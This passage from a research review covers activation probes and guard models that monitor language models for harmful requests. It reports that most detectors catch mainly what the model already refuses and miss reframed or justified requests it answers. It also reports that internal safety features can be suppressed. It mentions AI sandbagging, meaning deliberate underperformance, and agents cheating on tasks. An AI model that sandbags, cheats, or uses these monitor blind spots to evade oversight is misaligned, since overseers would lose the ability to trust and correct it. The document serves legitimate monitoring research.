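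They tested 38 activation-based detectors, each of which reads either the last token of the user's request or the last token of the chat formatting, just before the reply begins. The table gives medians over the 15 models. These models refused about 4.5% of the harmless prompts.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 31.5% |
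| Text classifier using sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

The linear probe and the text classifier trained on the same 4,000 examples, but the text classifier did not use the monitored model's activations. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. It caught only 23% at the end of the request, where its developers intended it to work. On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so an ordinary test would have revealed none of these differences.

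Latent Guard beat the refusals when it read the token just before the reply. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's detector predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and define

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

$\Pi$ is 0 if a detector's score depends only on the request, since A's and B's detectors then rank the prompts identically, and 1 if each detector perfectly predicts its own model's refusals. For Latent Guard just before the reply, $\Pi$ was 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. It was between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 detectors at the end of the request, and at least 0.25 for every detector that clearly beat the refusals. The better detectors therefore mostly measure whether the model will refuse, so they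 tend to miss requests that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

Such a detector beat the refusals because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for standard phrases, which missed many. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had classed as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. The rest were mostly partial or sanitised answers and refusals worded differently.

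This allows a rough estimate of what the detector adds. It flagged 18% of the harmful prompts that the search classed as answered, which is $0.68 \times 0.18 \approx 12\%$ of all harmful prompts. If one in ten of those replies gave harmful help, as in the audit, the useful gain is about 1 percentage point. In a separate sample of 12 replies to flagged prompts, three or four complied outright, which would raise the gain to 3 or 4 points. Both samples are small.

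### How far that result extends

Whether a probe catches more harmful requests than the model itself refuses depends on the type of request, which the pooled figures don't show. When harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, the models refused only 5% of them, and most of the activation-based detectors caught more, up to 26% when reading activations at the end of the request. When requests had only surface changes such as slang and misspellings, the models refused 65%, and most detectors reading activations at the end of the request caught fewer.

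The detectors were also simpler than those used in production. Each read a single token and was trained on at most 2,000 examples per class. Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that combine scores across a whole text. They set each threshold using about 24 harmless prompts per model, so the results for any one model are noisy.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) did include an attention probe, which had the same problem. Karne wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, varying only how openly they stated the aim, and recorded which ones Gemma 4 31B answered. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat prompts. The figures below are for the least explicit versions.

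| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

The probes and the two guard models have similar results in the first column, but the guards caught more than twice as many of the requests that the model answered. Another guard model, Llama Guard 3, caught only 4% of those requests.

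Combining monitors helped little in Karne's tests. With the total false positive rate held at 1%, averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs. But Anthropic's probe and fine-tuned classifier performed much better combined than either did alone. Anthropic trained both for one narrow area of harm, while Karne combined general-purpose monitors, most of which gave higher harm scores to text with explicit wording.

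McKenzie and colleagues and Goodfire both compared their probes with language-model monitors but did not control for the model's own refusals. That control hardly applies to their concepts, because a medical question can be high-stakes and still deserve an answer, and an agent that cheats on a task is not refusing anything. The control matters for harmful requests, where some of the evidence is favorable. Kramár and colleagues' probe caught more than half of their rewritten attacks, which still drew harmful answers rather than refusals.

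An operator can test a probe for this before relying on it. The test set should include harmful requests that the target model actually answers, as judged by people or models reading the full replies, and the operator should report the probe's catch rate on those requests separately. Training on such requests may also help. Karne fine-tuned the guard model Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in several wordings, and its catch rate on harmful requests that the target model answered rose from 24% to 89%. Karne did not try this with probes.

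### The concept is missing at the layer or token

A concept can depend on words that come after the token a probe reads. In the XSTest questions about killing a person and killing a Python process, the activations at "kill" are identical, so no probe can separate the two questions at that token.

Some concepts appear in a model's activations only after the prompt ends. A coding agent, for example, may consider cheating only after several honest attempts have failed. A probe applied only to the user's request would correctly find nothing, and detecting the change would require applying the probe throughout the agent's work.

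A detector can also fail if it reads too early a layer. Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard to one layer at a time, just before the reply. Below 30% of the depth, its score was almost unrelated to each model's decision to refuse. The relation strengthened from about 40% or 50% of the depth onwards and was strongest in the last third of the network. If a model were cut off at a quarter of its depth, a probe could still detect the subject of a request, but Latent Guard's score would be almost useless for predicting whether the full model would refuse.

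The backbone may also fail to represent the concept at any layer. This is a particular risk when an operator monitors a strong closed model by running a small open model on the same text. If the small model fails to interpret a request, none of its layers will contain a clear sign of what the request is for.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which the network starts to represent something relevant but other parts of the network suppress it. The paper uses transcoders, which re-express one step of a layer as a long list of features, about 99% of which are zero on any given prompt. A feature becomes active only when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2. On a cooking question, the total input is 0.5, so the feature stays at zero. On a harmful request, the text contributes 5 but other active features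 contribute −4, so the total input is 1, which is still below the threshold. A detector that reads this feature gets zero in both cases.

To find features that matter for refusal, Swain and Dutta selected 50 candidates in each of five models and switched them off one at a time. Depending on the model, switching off 78% to 100% of the candidates individually turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. They then compared refused requests with reframed versions that the model answered, following ten features in each of three models. Of these 30 features, 20 were less active on the reframed version, and for 19 of those 20, suppression from other features had increased. In Qwen3-8B, the two features that ranked highest on their measure lost 55% and 60% of their activity, while suppression of them more than tripled.

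This is good evidence that safety-related features can be suppressed while the request stays the same. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary probe would miss the request, because a probe uses the whole activation, including the features that cause the suppression. Swain and Dutta found that a score based on suppression separated harmful from harmless prompts better than a linear probe on feature activity, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.42 in Qwen3-8B. But 0.42 is worse than chance and far below what other researchers get from linear probes on harmful prompts, so the baseline was probably poor. Restoring a suppressed feature rarely restored the refusal, which suggests that refusal depends on many features.

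A network stopped early may not compute these features. All the candidates in Qwen3-8B were in the last seven of its 36 layers, and about half were in the last one, so a model cut before those layers would contain none of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that affected refusal began as early as layer 9 of 26. An operator choosing where to cut a network should therefore add to the test set reframed requests that the full model answers, and compare layers on those requests separately.

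### Pressure on the activations

A model's inputs and training can both make readings of its activations less reliable, so neither AI developers nor the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies on internal signals alone.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) set out the institute's view in *Loss of Oversight*, after interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They consider methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They rate simple linear probes as the most developed of these methods, since some companies have started using them in production.

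In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from tests of new models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. These losses mainly affect methods other than probes, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Developers may therefore come to depend more on probes while the limits of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood", according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

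*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, also states that every known method of overseeing AI lets some misbehaviour through. It recommends monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise combine their probes with stronger monitors.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, is more hopeful. It argues that probes can reach knowledge a model holds but does not express, and describes early results on robustness under pressure as promising. UK AISI tested whether probes could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Its first results, on models that had only been told to underperform, were very positive. When UK AISI trained models to underperform instead,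 the probes got worse, though not equally for every model, and the researchers revised many of their initial views.
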